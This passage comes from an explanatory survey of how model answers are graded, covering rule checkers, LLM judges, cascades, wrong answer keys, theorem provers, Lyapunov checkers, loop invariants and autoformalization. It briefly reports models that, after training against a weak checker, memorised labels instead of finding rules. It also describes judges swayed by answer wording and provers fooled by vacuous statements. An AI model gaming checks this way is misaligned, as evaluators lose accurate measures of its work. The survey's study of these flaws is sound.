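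Xin attributes 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX mode to whitespace and punctuation. For example, it accepts one half but rejects one half followed by a full stop. The figure is high partly because half of all the variants tested were of this type. The LaTeX mode rejected rewritten sets at about the same rate (37.5%, against 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation). Models do not write these variants in equal proportions, and none of the percentages estimates recall on real answers. But the choice of program can matter a great deal. The two modes of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the variants, so a report that says only "scored with Math-Verify" omits an important detail, the mode used.

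Xin also found that the cascade accepts some wrong numbers. With a relative tolerance t, a checker accepts an answer a for a reference b if

|a − b| ≤ t × |b|

For an answer that is off by one, the left side is 1, so the checker accepts it whenever |b| is at least 1/t. With t = 0.0001, the threshold is 10,000. In the audit, the cascade accepted every off-by-one answer at or above that size and none below it, for a total of 16.0% of the 1,287 it judged. The other three configurations accepted none. This tolerance lets 12,871 pass when the correct count is 12,870. Evaluators can avoid the problem by requiring exact equality for whole-number references and allowing a tolerance only when the question calls for an approximation.

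### Recall on the answers that models write

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured three rule checkers on real model answers. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics collections, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as right or wrong. They also tested the checkers on a collection of general science questions. The table shows each checker's recall on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

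| Collection | VERL (mostly string matching) | Qwen-Math | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepscaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| General science | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Precision was 98% or higher everywhere, so nearly all the answers these checkers accepted were correct, and their scores are usable as lower bounds. The bound is fairly tight on MATH but very loose on science questions, where the programs rejected about half or more of the correct answers.

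Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder questions with more complicated answers. Scores from these checkers therefore tend to understate the gap between weaker and stronger models.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at answers that a rule checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and the checker rejected 226,000 of its boxed answers. Two other language models reread the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. Xu and colleagues inspected 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

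The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all responses. The checker wrongly rejected about 9% of the roughly one million responses. It accepted at most about 774,000, so its recall was at most about 90%, similar to what Huang and colleagues found for mathematics.

The most common cause was a difference in wording, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came next, then notation, such as k < −5 for the interval from minus infinity to −5. But some of the paper's examples of equivalent answers are debatable, such as 1.3% for 1.27%. A stricter definition of a valid answer would lower the 38.5%.

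Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several checkers on 750 answers to 250 problems that Xu and colleagues had selected for having answers that are hard to verify. One checker was a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, so the evaluator has to choose the score at which an answer passes. The published recall, false-accept rates and accuracies imply that about 51.5% of the answers were correct. The last column uses A = sp + f(1 − p) to calculate the share of answers each checker would have marked correct.

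| Checker | Recall, s | False-accept rate, f | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL string rules | 10.1% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Math-Verify, called directly | 38.6% | 1.6% | 21% |
| Math-Verify, through VERL | 68.4% | 0.0% | 35% |
| Judge trained for the task | 49.5% | 6.3% | 29% |
| Reward model, pass mark 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 41% |
| Reward model, pass mark 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 50% |
| Reward model, pass mark 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 70% |

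Scores for the same answers range from 5% to 70%, depending on the checker. The reward model with a pass mark of 5 comes closest to the true rate, but only because its many false accepts and false rejections nearly cancel out.

### Rules first, then a judge

Because rules rarely accept wrong answers and judges can recognise unusual forms, many evaluators let the rules accept what they can and send everything else to a judge. Write s₁ and f₁ for the rules' recall and false-accept rate, and s₂ and f₂ for the judge's rates on the answers that the rules did not accept. For the whole cascade,

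s = s₁ + (1 − s₁) s₂

f = f₁ + (1 − f₁) f₂

Adding a judge therefore cannot lower recall or the false-accept rate, and it usually raises both. The gain in recall can be worth the extra false accepts. On the Skywork-OR1 questions, Huang and colleagues raised recall from 87.7% to 97.6% by adding a small judge trained for this task, while precision fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

The formula uses the judge's recall on the answers that the first checker rejected, which can be much lower than its overall recall. Qwen2.5-7B, a general 7-billion-parameter model, accepted 95.4% of all correct answers to MATH questions when used alone, but only 43% of those that Math-Verify had rejected. Math-Verify's own recall was 95.1%, so the cascade's recall is 95.1% + 4.9% × 43%, or 97.2%, which is the figure that Huang and colleagues measured.

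When the rules miss most correct answers, the judge largely determines the score. *StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a physics benchmark from a different team than the word-list experiments, assigns each reference answer one of nine types, such as number, equation, interval or short phrase, and applies a separate rule to each type. In an analysis of the checker, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 280 olympiad sub-problems 24 times, for a total of 6,720 answers.

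| | Answers | Share of 6,720 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the rules | 739 | 11.0% |
| Accepted by the judge after the rules rejected them | 1,753 | 26.1% |
| Rejected by both | 4,228 | 62.9% |

The rules alone would give a score of 11.0%, but the cascade gives 37.1% (2,492 out of 6,720). The developers did not run the judge on the 739 answers that the rules accepted, and assumed it would have accepted them too. If the judge is always right, the rules found 739 of the 2,492 correct answers, a recall of 29.7%. Most of the additional acceptances were equations, intervals, numbers, ordered lists and short phrases. The rules alone were nearly sufficient for multiple-choice and true-or-false answers.

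No person labelled these answers, so the table does not show how often the judge was wrong. If the judge accepted every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, about 220 of its acceptances would be mistakes, and the correct rate would be about 34%. If it accepted 10% of the wrong ones, the correct rate would be about 30%. Publishing the two shares separately, 11.0% from the rules and 26.1% from the judge, lets readers see how much of the score depends on the judge.

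In most cascades, the rules can only accept answers, but Zhao and colleagues also let them reject answers. Their system collects recurring mistakes on 5,000 labelled examples and writes code to handle some of them. The code returns "correct", "incorrect" or "no decision", and the system adds new code to the checker only if it causes no new errors on the examples. On average across four labelled benchmarks, exact match agreed with the labels 57.4% of the time, Math-Verify 65.8%, and a GPT-5.4-Mini judge with the benchmarks' own prompts 91.0%. The same judge with Zhao and colleagues' prompt and code reached 93.1%, and the code cut calls to the judge by 32%.

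### How judges work and why they err

A model judge needs a prompt that clearly defines which answers count as equivalent. The prompt in *StudyBench* includes the problem, the official solution, the reference, the student's full solution and the extracted answer. The judge must ignore the derivation, decide only whether the final answers are equivalent, and return TRUE or FALSE with a short justification. Allowed variations include different units, rounding, synonyms, and errors of up to about 2% when the question asks for an estimate.

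Huang and colleagues gave their untrained judges only the reference and the answer, because small models tended to reason more than the comparison required. This takes less compute, but without the question the judge has no information about whether an exact value is required or which unit the answer should use.

Model judges often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on 500 MATH problems, where a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. With that judge, a model that is right 20% of the time would score about 44%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score about 64%.

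Several things make model judges more likely to accept an answer. Prompts such as the one in *StudyBench* mostly list reasons to overlook a difference, because their writers want to accept correct answers that string rules reject. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges are easier to mislead when they write out their reasoning before a verdict, since an answer's wording can steer that reasoning. They found that judges trained to give a direct verdict were harder to fool. Judges can also accept answers with no content, so evaluators should reject these before they reach the judge.

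Some model-based checkers more often make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, rejected 39.2% of correct answers in one study but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The same model accepted 46.4% of wrong answers in Tao and colleagues' test with a pass mark of 1. The rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different problems and the wrong answers in the first study were artificial corruptions of correct ones.

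Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found that nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation r, n judges are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nine judges are then equivalent to two when r is about 0.44. In Kohli's study, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to what nine independent judges would achieve.

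Different types of checker can share errors too. *Toward Unified Evaluation of Mathematical AI* compared several ways of grading 150 mathematical proofs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two checkers agree only as often as chance and 1 when they always agree, was between 0.04 and 0.28 for different types of checker. In 48% of the disagreements, a language-model judge and a model that scores each step of the reasoning were both too lenient. Acceptance by two such checkers is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct.

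### Testing a judge on labelled answers

Because s and f vary with the questions and the model, the evaluator needs trusted labels for a sample of answers from the models to be scored. At least two people should label each answer without seeing the judge's verdicts, so that disagreements between them expose unclear criteria for correctness. In a cascade, most of the labeling effort should go into answers that the rules rejected, since the judge scores only those.

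The evaluator then calculates s from the correct answers and f from the wrong ones. Accuracy alone can hide a serious problem, because a judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate if 90% of the leftover answers are wrong. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If a judge accepts 5 of 100 wrong answers, the estimated f is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%.

Labelled samples usually contain few near misses, so adding some is worthwhile. Xin's method works for judges as well as for rules, because the evaluator can rewrite a reference without changing its meaning, or change it slightly so that it is wrong. Useful wrong answers include a number off by one, a flipped sign, a set with one solution missing, and a correct number with the wrong unit. These cases test specific weaknesses, but the evaluator should exclude them when estimating s and f, since real models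 may rarely make such errors.

Huang and colleagues compared their GPT-4o labels with the judgments of two people on 1,000 answers. Agreement was high (kappa 0.93), though slightly lower on the hardest mathematics collection and on science (0.91 on both). The people had the same instructions and references as GPT-4o, so the test shows that GPT-4o judges equivalence much as people do, but not whether the references are right.

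Some errors come from the question rather than the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. By the formula above, eight such answers give less information than two independent ones. A labelled sample should therefore cover many questions with one or two answers each. An evaluator who knows s and f can also use them to correct the score, as a later section explains.

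### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All these methods examine only the final answer, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning. Two sign errors can cancel, or the model can guess. In 2022 Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions from Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics and science, that reached the right final answer. They estimated that about 8% contained wrong reasoning, with a higher share on harder problems. If half of a model's answers are correct and 8% of those rest on wrong reasoning, 46% of its solutions are fully valid.

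Minerva is several generations old, so its rate is weak evidence about current models. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a more recent paper, still describes the reasoning behind correct final answers as often flawed. The problem was more extreme in a 2026 experiment by Helff and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi include in their survey. Models received labelled examples and had to write a general rule that explained the labels, but the checker tested only whether the rule predicted the labels correctly. After training against such a checker, models often listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. That is the highest figure for any model, and it comes from training against a checker with this weakness, so it is not an estimate for ordinary mathematics problems.

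An evaluator who counts such answers as wrong also needs to check the reasoning, for example by having experts read a random sample of the accepted solutions. Automatic graders of reasoning exist, but their quality is uncertain. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on individual steps in mathematical solutions.

Question design can also reduce lucky guesses. A long formula is harder to guess than yes, no or a small whole number, but rule checkers handle long formulas worst.

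### Wrong answer keys

When the reference is wrong, even a perfect comparison rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the mistake. If a share w of the references is wrong, and the model answers a share p of questions correctly both overall and on those with wrong references, its score drops by about w × p. With 3% of the references wrong, a model that is right half the time loses 1.5 percentage points, and a model that is always right scores 97%. Wrong references therefore lower high scores the most, and small differences between strong models may come mainly from these errors.

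References are wrong or incomplete fairly often. The two models that reread rejected answers for Xu and colleagues also found three questions with wrong references, although this was not the aim. Zhu and Kang (2026), another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, collected answers that a checker had marked wrong to use as deliberately bad training labels. They found that 16.4% were correct and had been rejected because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence test had failed.

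To find questions with a wrong key, evaluators can look for those where several strong models agree with one another but not with the key, and have an expert solve them afresh. Models can share a mistake, so their agreement alone should not replace the key. This search misses wrong keys that the models happen to repeat, which can only be found by checking a random sample of the questions that models got right. After correcting a key, the evaluator has to rescore every model tested on the old version, because the correction raises some scores and lowers others.

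## Checking outputs with theorem provers and solvers

Theorem provers and solvers can often check an output without a reference answer, so they avoid errors from wrong answer keys. The evaluator turns the model's output into a precise claim, such as "this function satisfies these conditions", and runs software that tries to prove the claim. If the software finds a proof, the output is correct, even if nobody had written that answer before. If it finds none, the output may be wrong, or the software may have needed more time.

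### From an output to a proof

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that Lean, a widely used theorem prover, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Programmers use types to say what kind of thing a piece of data is, so 7 might have the type "whole number". Similarly, a proof that the number r is less than 1 has the type "r < 1". A computer can check the proof mechanically by checking that the object has the right type.

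*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives a small example, a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1, where a, b and c are whole numbers. The first of its two steps uses a library theorem to show that a ≤ c, and the second uses another to show that a ≤ c + 1. Lean turns these steps into a single object, the proof term, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it. If a person or a language model writes a bad step, the kernel rejects the result. The evaluator therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the author of the proof.

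Evaluators still need rules about what counts as a proof, because Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof or add an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof. Without such rules, a model could "prove" any theorem by adding it as an axiom. *ProofEvolve* (2026), which describes a system that searches for Lean proofs, uses typical rules. A proof must have no gaps, prove exactly the given statement, and depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones. The rules also exclude a shortcut that runs compiled code to get an answer, because the shortcut relies on an extra axiom. Each check stops after 300 seconds.

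If the model's output is itself a proof, the software only has to check it. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, gave six language models one attempt at each of 100 theorems from real projects written for Coq, another theorem prover. Coq accepted 21 of the 600 proofs. People had already proved all 100 theorems, so the 579 rejections don't mean that any theorem was false. Ryan and colleagues used the human proofs only to confirm that each theorem was provable and to sort the theorems by proof length, so a model's proof could pass without resembling the human one.

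If the output is a formula or a statement, the software has to find a proof as well as check it. It tries possible steps until it completes a proof or reaches its time limit. No program can settle every mathematical statement, so some will stay undecided however long the limit is.

Showing that a claim is false takes a separate proof or a counterexample. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that translate mathematics into Lean, uses the false claim that if a > b and b > c, then c > a. The values a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1 refute it, because they satisfy both assumptions but not the conclusion.

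### Filling gaps in theorems

Rabe and colleagues trained a network to fill in hidden parts of formulas from a library of computer-checked mathematics that covers topics from arithmetic to topology. They then tested it on theorems it had not seen, hiding either an assumption or one side of an equation. The network gave its eight best guesses for each problem.

The reference was among the eight guesses for 40.85% of the assumptions and 46.57% of the equations, compared with 96.21% on the easier task of naming a symbol's type. A symbol usually has one correct type, but assumptions and equations often have several right answers. For example, in one theorem, x₁/y₁ = x₂/y₂ exactly when x₁y₂ = x₂y₁, given an assumption about y₁ and y₂. The reference assumption is that both are positive. Assuming only that neither is zero is enough, and it is a better answer because it covers more cases, but it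 counts as wrong under exact match.

Rabe and colleagues put every guess back into its theorem and sent the result to DeepHOL, an automated prover for this library. They counted a guess as provable if DeepHOL proved the completed theorem, or if that theorem matched the original or appeared in the training data. They counted a provable guess as new if the completed theorem neither matched the original nor appeared in the training data.

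| | Assumptions | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with the reference among eight guesses | 40.85% | 46.57% |
| Guesses identical to the reference | about 5.1% | about 5.8% |
| Guesses that are provable | 32.19% | 19.61% |
| Guesses that are provable and new | 26.20% | 12.28% |

The first row is a share of problems and the other rows are shares of guesses, so 40.85% and 32.19% can't be compared directly. At most one of the eight guesses for a problem can match the reference, so dividing the first row by eight gives the share of guesses that match, shown in the second row. By that measure, the prover accepted about six times as many assumptions as exact match did, and more than three times as many equations.

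The provable share is low partly because the network had to give eight guesses even when only one was good. Rabe and colleagues point out that there are many more ways to write a false statement than a true one, and see the results as evidence that the network favours true statements. Some guesses were close to the right answer. For the theorem that says when xⁿ = 1, the network gave "x = 1 or n = 1" instead of "x = 1 or n = 0".

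The provable shares are all lower bounds, because the prover, DeepHOL, could prove only about 58% of known theorems and probably missed many true guesses too. The fraction of true guesses it missed may not be 42%, since the network's statements may be easier or harder to prove than the human ones. A later section explains when an evaluator can correct for this by dividing by the checker's recall.

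### True statements of little value

A prover accepts any true statement, including vacuous ones such as a theorem that assumes "False". Given "x = ?", a model can answer x, which is trivially true. Rabe and colleagues inspected the guesses and found several answers like these. A model can also repeat theorems from its training data, which the prover would accept too.

The network produced a lot of repetition when asked for theorems without being given any part of one. The test used two versions of the network. Training for one was equally likely to hide any part of a formula, while training for the other was more likely to hide longer parts. Each version produced 1,024 statements. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

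| Training choice | Provable | Provable and new |
|---|---|---|
| All parts equally likely | 82.32% (843) | 12.70% (130) |
| Longer parts favoured | 97.75% (1,001) | 0.59% (6) |

The second version ranks higher by share of provable statements, although nearly everything it wrote was a copy. The first version wrote more false or unproved statements than the second, but also over twenty times as many new theorems.

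Checking for novelty catches copies but not trivial new statements, so Rabe and colleagues also tested whether the new theorems were useful. They added each set of new theorems to the library and ran DeepHOL on its usual problems, finding over 200,000 proofs with each set. After finding a proof, DeepHOL removes each theorem the proof cites, one at a time, and checks whether the proof still works. A new theorem counted as useful if at least one proof needed it.

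| Source of the theorems | Added to the library | Useful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing assumptions | 3,857 | 3,445 | 89% |
| Missing sides of equations | 3,440 | 979 | 28% |
| No prompt | 130 | 49 | 38% |

This test removes most trivial statements. A theorem that assumes "False" can hardly ever help, because a proof would have to establish "False" before using it. However, Rabe and colleagues call the test a relatively low bar, and some of the most used theorems were old ones with the variables renamed. The novelty test compared text, as exact match does, so it counted these as new. Others were real additions, such as the theorem that if b = a + c then a = b − c, which was used 1,728 times. People had proved it inside many longer proofs but had never added it to the library.

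Contradictory assumptions can be harder to spot than the word "False". Cornish and colleagues give the example of an equation like 3ˣ = 5 where x must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies it, so any conclusion follows. An evaluator can test for this by asking the prover to prove the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. If the prover can prove both conclusions, the assumptions contradict each other and the statement is vacuous. If it cannot, the assumptions may still be contradictory, because the prover can miss a proof that exists.

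### Functions that certify stability

Alfarano and colleagues trained networks to find Lyapunov functions for systems of equations that give each quantity's rate of change in terms of the current values. Such systems can model planets, robots or epidemics. They often have a resting point, where nothing changes. A system is stable if it always stays near that point after starting close enough to it.

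A Lyapunov function V is zero at a system's resting point, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit far away. Its value never rises as the system moves. Since V is small only near the resting point, a system that starts where V is small stays near that point.

A system's many Lyapunov functions can differ in form as well as coefficients. For one system of three equations, the network proposed one function with 5 terms and another with 11, and software confirmed both by checking the Lyapunov conditions directly.

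For systems made of polynomials, Alfarano and colleagues used a sum-of-squares check. The idea is that a square is never negative, so a formula that is a sum of squares is never negative either. One of their systems, with x and y as the quantities, is

x′ = 2y² and y′ = −10y

where x′ and y′ are the rates of change. The network proposed

V = 10x² + 2xy² + 3y⁴ + 6y²

The term 2xy² is negative when x is negative, so it is not obvious that V is always positive. But V can also be written as

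V = 9x² + (x + y²)² + 2y⁴ + 6y²

Every part is now a square multiplied by a positive number, and the total is zero only if x and y are both zero. To find how V changes over time, multiply its slope in each direction by the rate of change in that direction, and add the results. This gives

V′ = (20x + 2y²)(2y²) + (4xy + 12y³ + 12y)(−10y) = −116y⁴ − 120y²

V′ is never positive, so V never rises and the system is stable.

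Anyone can check the squares by multiplying them out. The software finds them by numerical optimisation, which may fail even when V is valid, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The optimisation also gives rounded numbers. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025) note in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* that turning these into an exact formula takes an extra step, which people often do by ad hoc rules. A sum-of-squares check is therefore a little less certain than a proof that has passed Lean's kernel.

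Alfarano and colleagues also used an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a formula combining logic and arithmetic. The solver searched for a violation, meaning a point away from the resting point where V is not positive or where V rises. If the solver shows that there is no such point, V passes. Their solver, dReal, calculates the range of values a formula can take over a whole region, and splits the region if the range is too wide to decide. This also works for formulas with sines or exponentials. However, the solver checks only a chosen ball around the resting point, so it proves a narrower claim than one about every starting point.

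As with traces and circuits, checking a Lyapunov function takes far less time than finding one. A standard program that searches for sum-of-squares Lyapunov functions took 935 seconds on average for a random polynomial system, with a limit of 2,400 seconds. Proposing one function with the network and checking it took 2.6 seconds.

### What timeouts do to a score

Alfarano and colleagues measured the recall of their two checkers by running them on functions they knew to be correct. To guarantee correctness, they chose V first and then built a system in which V′ is minus a sum of squares. The table compares the SMT solver's results, given earlier, with those of the sum-of-squares checker.

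| | SMT, 10 minutes | SMT, 60 minutes | Sum of squares, 10 minutes | Sum of squares, 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 82.6% | 94.1% | 89.6% | 95.3% |
| Timed out | 17.4% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Called incorrect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every miss was a timeout. With six times as long to run, the SMT solver's recall rose by 11.5 points and the sum-of-squares checker's by 5.7 points. Reports of such scores should therefore state the time limit and the hardware, because a faster computer does more work in ten minutes.

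Counting timeouts as wrong, as Alfarano and colleagues did, keeps the score a lower bound on accuracy, but it also favours simple outputs, because long formulas usually take longer to check. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. One writes short functions, and the checker confirms 95% of its correct ones in time. The other writes long functions, and the checker confirms 80% of its correct ones in time. The models score 85.5% and 72%, even though they are equally accurate.

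This bias can also affect training. Alfarano and colleagues added 1,000 functions that their software had confirmed to a training set of one million examples. The network then solved 13.5% of random systems with two or three equations, up from 11.7%. But the confirmed functions include only those that the software could check in time, so a network that trains on them may learn to write functions that are easy to check.

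Checkers also bias scores toward the kinds of formula they can handle. The system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so a checker that accepts only polynomials would reject every correct answer, including V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y², which one of the networks produced.

### Three verdicts and two bounds

A checker gives more information if it can refute outputs as well as prove them correct. It returns "proved" if it finds a proof that the output is correct, "refuted" if it finds a counterexample or a proof that the output is wrong, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

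In Lean, an evaluator can get these verdicts by running the prover on both the claim and its negation, as Cornish and colleagues do. They also record an inconclusive verdict if the prover changes the statement before proving it, since the result is then a proof of a different statement.

Let a be the share of outputs proved, r the share refuted, and u the share left inconclusive, so a + r + u = 1. If the checker's proofs and refutations are always right, the correct rate p satisfies

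a ≤ p ≤ 1 − r

This generalizes the earlier example, in which 50 accepted and 30 rejected outputs out of 100 gave a range from 50% to 70%. The bounds differ by u. Excluding the inconclusive outputs gives a/(a + r), which could be higher or lower than p.

Alfarano and colleagues also ran their SMT solver on functions the networks had proposed for random systems. After ten minutes, its results (shown in the table below) placed the share of correct functions between 87.3% and 98.1%. After two hours, the range was 92.2% to 98.0%. In the extra time, the solver settled nearly half of the open cases and found almost all of those correct. Judging by the paper's other counts, another checker had already accepted the functions given to the solver. If so, one of the two checkers was wrong about the 2% that the solver refuted.

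The same bounds apply to questions about the prompts. Nobody knows how many of the random systems have a Lyapunov function, so we can't tell whether a network that solves 11.8% of them is doing well. Failing to find a Lyapunov function is only weak evidence that a system is unstable, but Liu and Fitzsimmons show how to prove instability. They look for a function that never rises along any path and is lower at some point than at the resting point. The function would have to rise for a path from that lower point to reach the resting point, so the system does not always return to rest.

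They tried both kinds of proof on 100 random systems of each size, with a limit of one second per attempt. For systems with two variables and terms of degree at most two, the solver proved that 3% always return to rest and that 61% do not. For most of the other 36%, the solver established that no suitable function of the chosen form exists, though one of another form might. Very few timed out. The share of systems that always return to rest is therefore between 3% and 39%. For systems with three variables and terms of degree up to three, the share is between 0% and 62%.

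*MechGeo* (2026) describes a system that translates and proves geometry problems in Lean, and it includes an example in which refutations close the range. Six systems tried to prove the same 14 geometry statements. Three of them, including the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved none, while Aristotle proved one, LEAP proved two and MechGeo proved twelve. For the other two statements, MechGeo found counterexamples, which Lean verified. Both statements lacked an assumption, and MechGeo proved them after experts added it.

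| Claims | Proved | Refuted | Inconclusive | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Lyapunov functions are valid, 10 minutes | 87.3% | 1.9% | 10.8% | 87.3% to 98.1% |
| Proposed Lyapunov functions are valid, 2 hours | 92.2% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 92.2% to 98.0% |
| Random systems return to rest, 2 variables, degree 2 | 3% | 61% | 36% | 3% to 39% |
| Random systems return to rest, 3 variables, degree 3 | 0% | 38% | 62% | 0% to 62% |
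| Geometry statements, Aristotle's proofs only | 7.1% | 0% | 92.9% | 7.1% to 100% |
| Geometry statements, MechGeo | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 85.7% |

The developers compare MechGeo's 12 out of 14 with the other systems' results. They report the 14 out of 14 separately because it relies on repaired statements, which differ from the ones the other systems tried.

### Conditions that hold throughout a loop

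Researchers now use three-verdict checkers to test what language models write about programs. In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on loop invariants. A loop is a part of a program that repeats, and an invariant is a condition that holds before and after every repetition. Proofs about programs with loops need invariants because a loop may repeat any number of times, so a proof cannot examine each repetition separately.

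*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 100, then repeatedly adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y until y is zero or less. The goal is to prove that x ends up greater than y. A useful invariant is 5x + 3y = 300. It holds at the start, and it continues to hold because each repetition adds 15 to 5x and subtracts 15 from 3y. When the loop ends, y is at most zero, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60, which is greater than y.

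This loop has many other valid invariants. UAutomizer, a program that proves properties of other programs, generated one that lists 21 cases in 603 characters, while the equation takes 18 characters. Both are correct, but verification was about twice as fast with the equation, so under a tight time limit a checker might accept the equation and time out on the longer invariant.

An earlier study, from 2023, had scored models' invariants by comparing them with the output of Daikon, a tool that guesses invariants by watching a program run. Wei and colleagues object that Daikon's guesses can be wrong, and that the comparison can reject equivalent answers, such as a ≥ 1 in place of a > 0 when a is a whole number. They put two questions to UAutomizer instead:

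1. Does the proposed invariant hold?
2. If it does, does the program meet its goal?

If the answer to both questions is yes, the verifier has proved that the program meets its goal. If the answer to the second is no, the verifier has refuted the goal, whatever the answer to the first, because assuming the invariant can only rule out runs of the program, so a run that fails under the assumption also fails without it. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

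A model can easily write an invariant that is true but useless, such as the condition "true", which holds in every loop. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the invariant x > 0 is correct but does not help to prove that x never equals 700. The invariant "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" is enough to prove it, because 700 is divisible by 7.

In Wei and colleagues' test of 866 programs, UAutomizer verified 710 of the invariants generated by GPT-5.2 (82%) and 342 of those generated by Llama-3.1-8B (39%), a much smaller model. The true shares of correct invariants may be higher because the verifier can run out of time. But with a 60-second limit, GPT-5.2's invariants let UAutomizer solve only 21 programs that it could not solve alone, and Llama's only 5. With a 500-second limit, these counts fell to 1 and 0. So Wei and colleagues also measure how much each invariant speeds up the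 verifier. When selecting invariants for training, Pinto and colleagues exclude "true" and "false" and keep only correct ones that make verification faster.

### When provers improve

A lower bound from an old prover remains valid, but a stronger prover can raise it. Lean Workbook contains about 140,000 mathematical statements, mostly taken from an online problem-solving forum and translated into Lean. Before 2025, the available proofs covered 15,700 of them, which showed that at least 11% were true. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) raised the total to 29,700, or 21%. The model had trained on this collection, so its success rate there may not reflect its ability on new problems. The lower bound still holds because it depends only on whether the proofs are correct.

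For the same reason, if someone ran a stronger prover on the same guesses and kept DeepHOL's proofs, the 32.19% that Rabe and colleagues reported in 2020 could rise but not fall. A stronger prover can also refute more guesses, which lowers the upper bound, as happened with the two geometry statements.

Scores from different provers are therefore hard to compare. If a new model scores 50% with this year's prover and an old one scored 35% with a prover from three years ago, some or all of the difference may come from the prover. To find out, the evaluator has to run the same prover with the same time limit on both models' outputs. This is possible only if someone kept the old model's outputs, and publishing them lets others recheck them later.

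A proof can stop working when the prover or its library changes, so an evaluator who publishes proofs should record the exact versions that accepted them. *ProofEvolve* describes a recheck of the Goedel-Prover project's released proofs, using a fixed version of Lean and the acceptance rules described above. The recheck kept 20,554 proofs, compared with 29,700 solved statements. The rest are not necessarily wrong, as some may have timed out or relied on a different library version, and others may not have been in the release.

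## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

A proof establishes only its formal statement, which someone first has to translate from the problem into a language such as Lean. A wrong translation can still compile and even have a proof. Researchers now train language models to do this translation, called autoformalization, and evaluators have to score the results.

An informal statement usually has many valid formal translations. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, give the example of "f is a constant function". A translator can write that all values of f agree, that f always takes some value c, or that f equals a constant function. All three are reasonable, although they can differ in meaning in odd cases, such as a function with no inputs.

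### Compiling and matching the reference

Lean compiles a statement only if every name in it exists and every operation applies to the right type of object. This test is fast and needs no reference, but it is a weak check of meaning. In *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four Lean experts judge translations that had compiled. The experts judged 122 of 205 translations (59.5%) faithful for miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 49 of 93 (52.7%) for ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises.

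Compile rates can also rank models in the wrong order. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) gave each model 50 attempts per ProofNet exercise and kept one that compiled, if any did. Llemma 34B, an open model for mathematics, produced a compiling statement for 84.2% of the test exercises, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o. When people read the statements, they found 28.3% of Llemma's correct and 45.1% of GPT-4o's.

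Exact match, by contrast, rejects most faithful translations. Even with all spaces removed, only 14 of the 122 faithful miniF2F translations and none of the 49 from ProofNet were identical to the reference.

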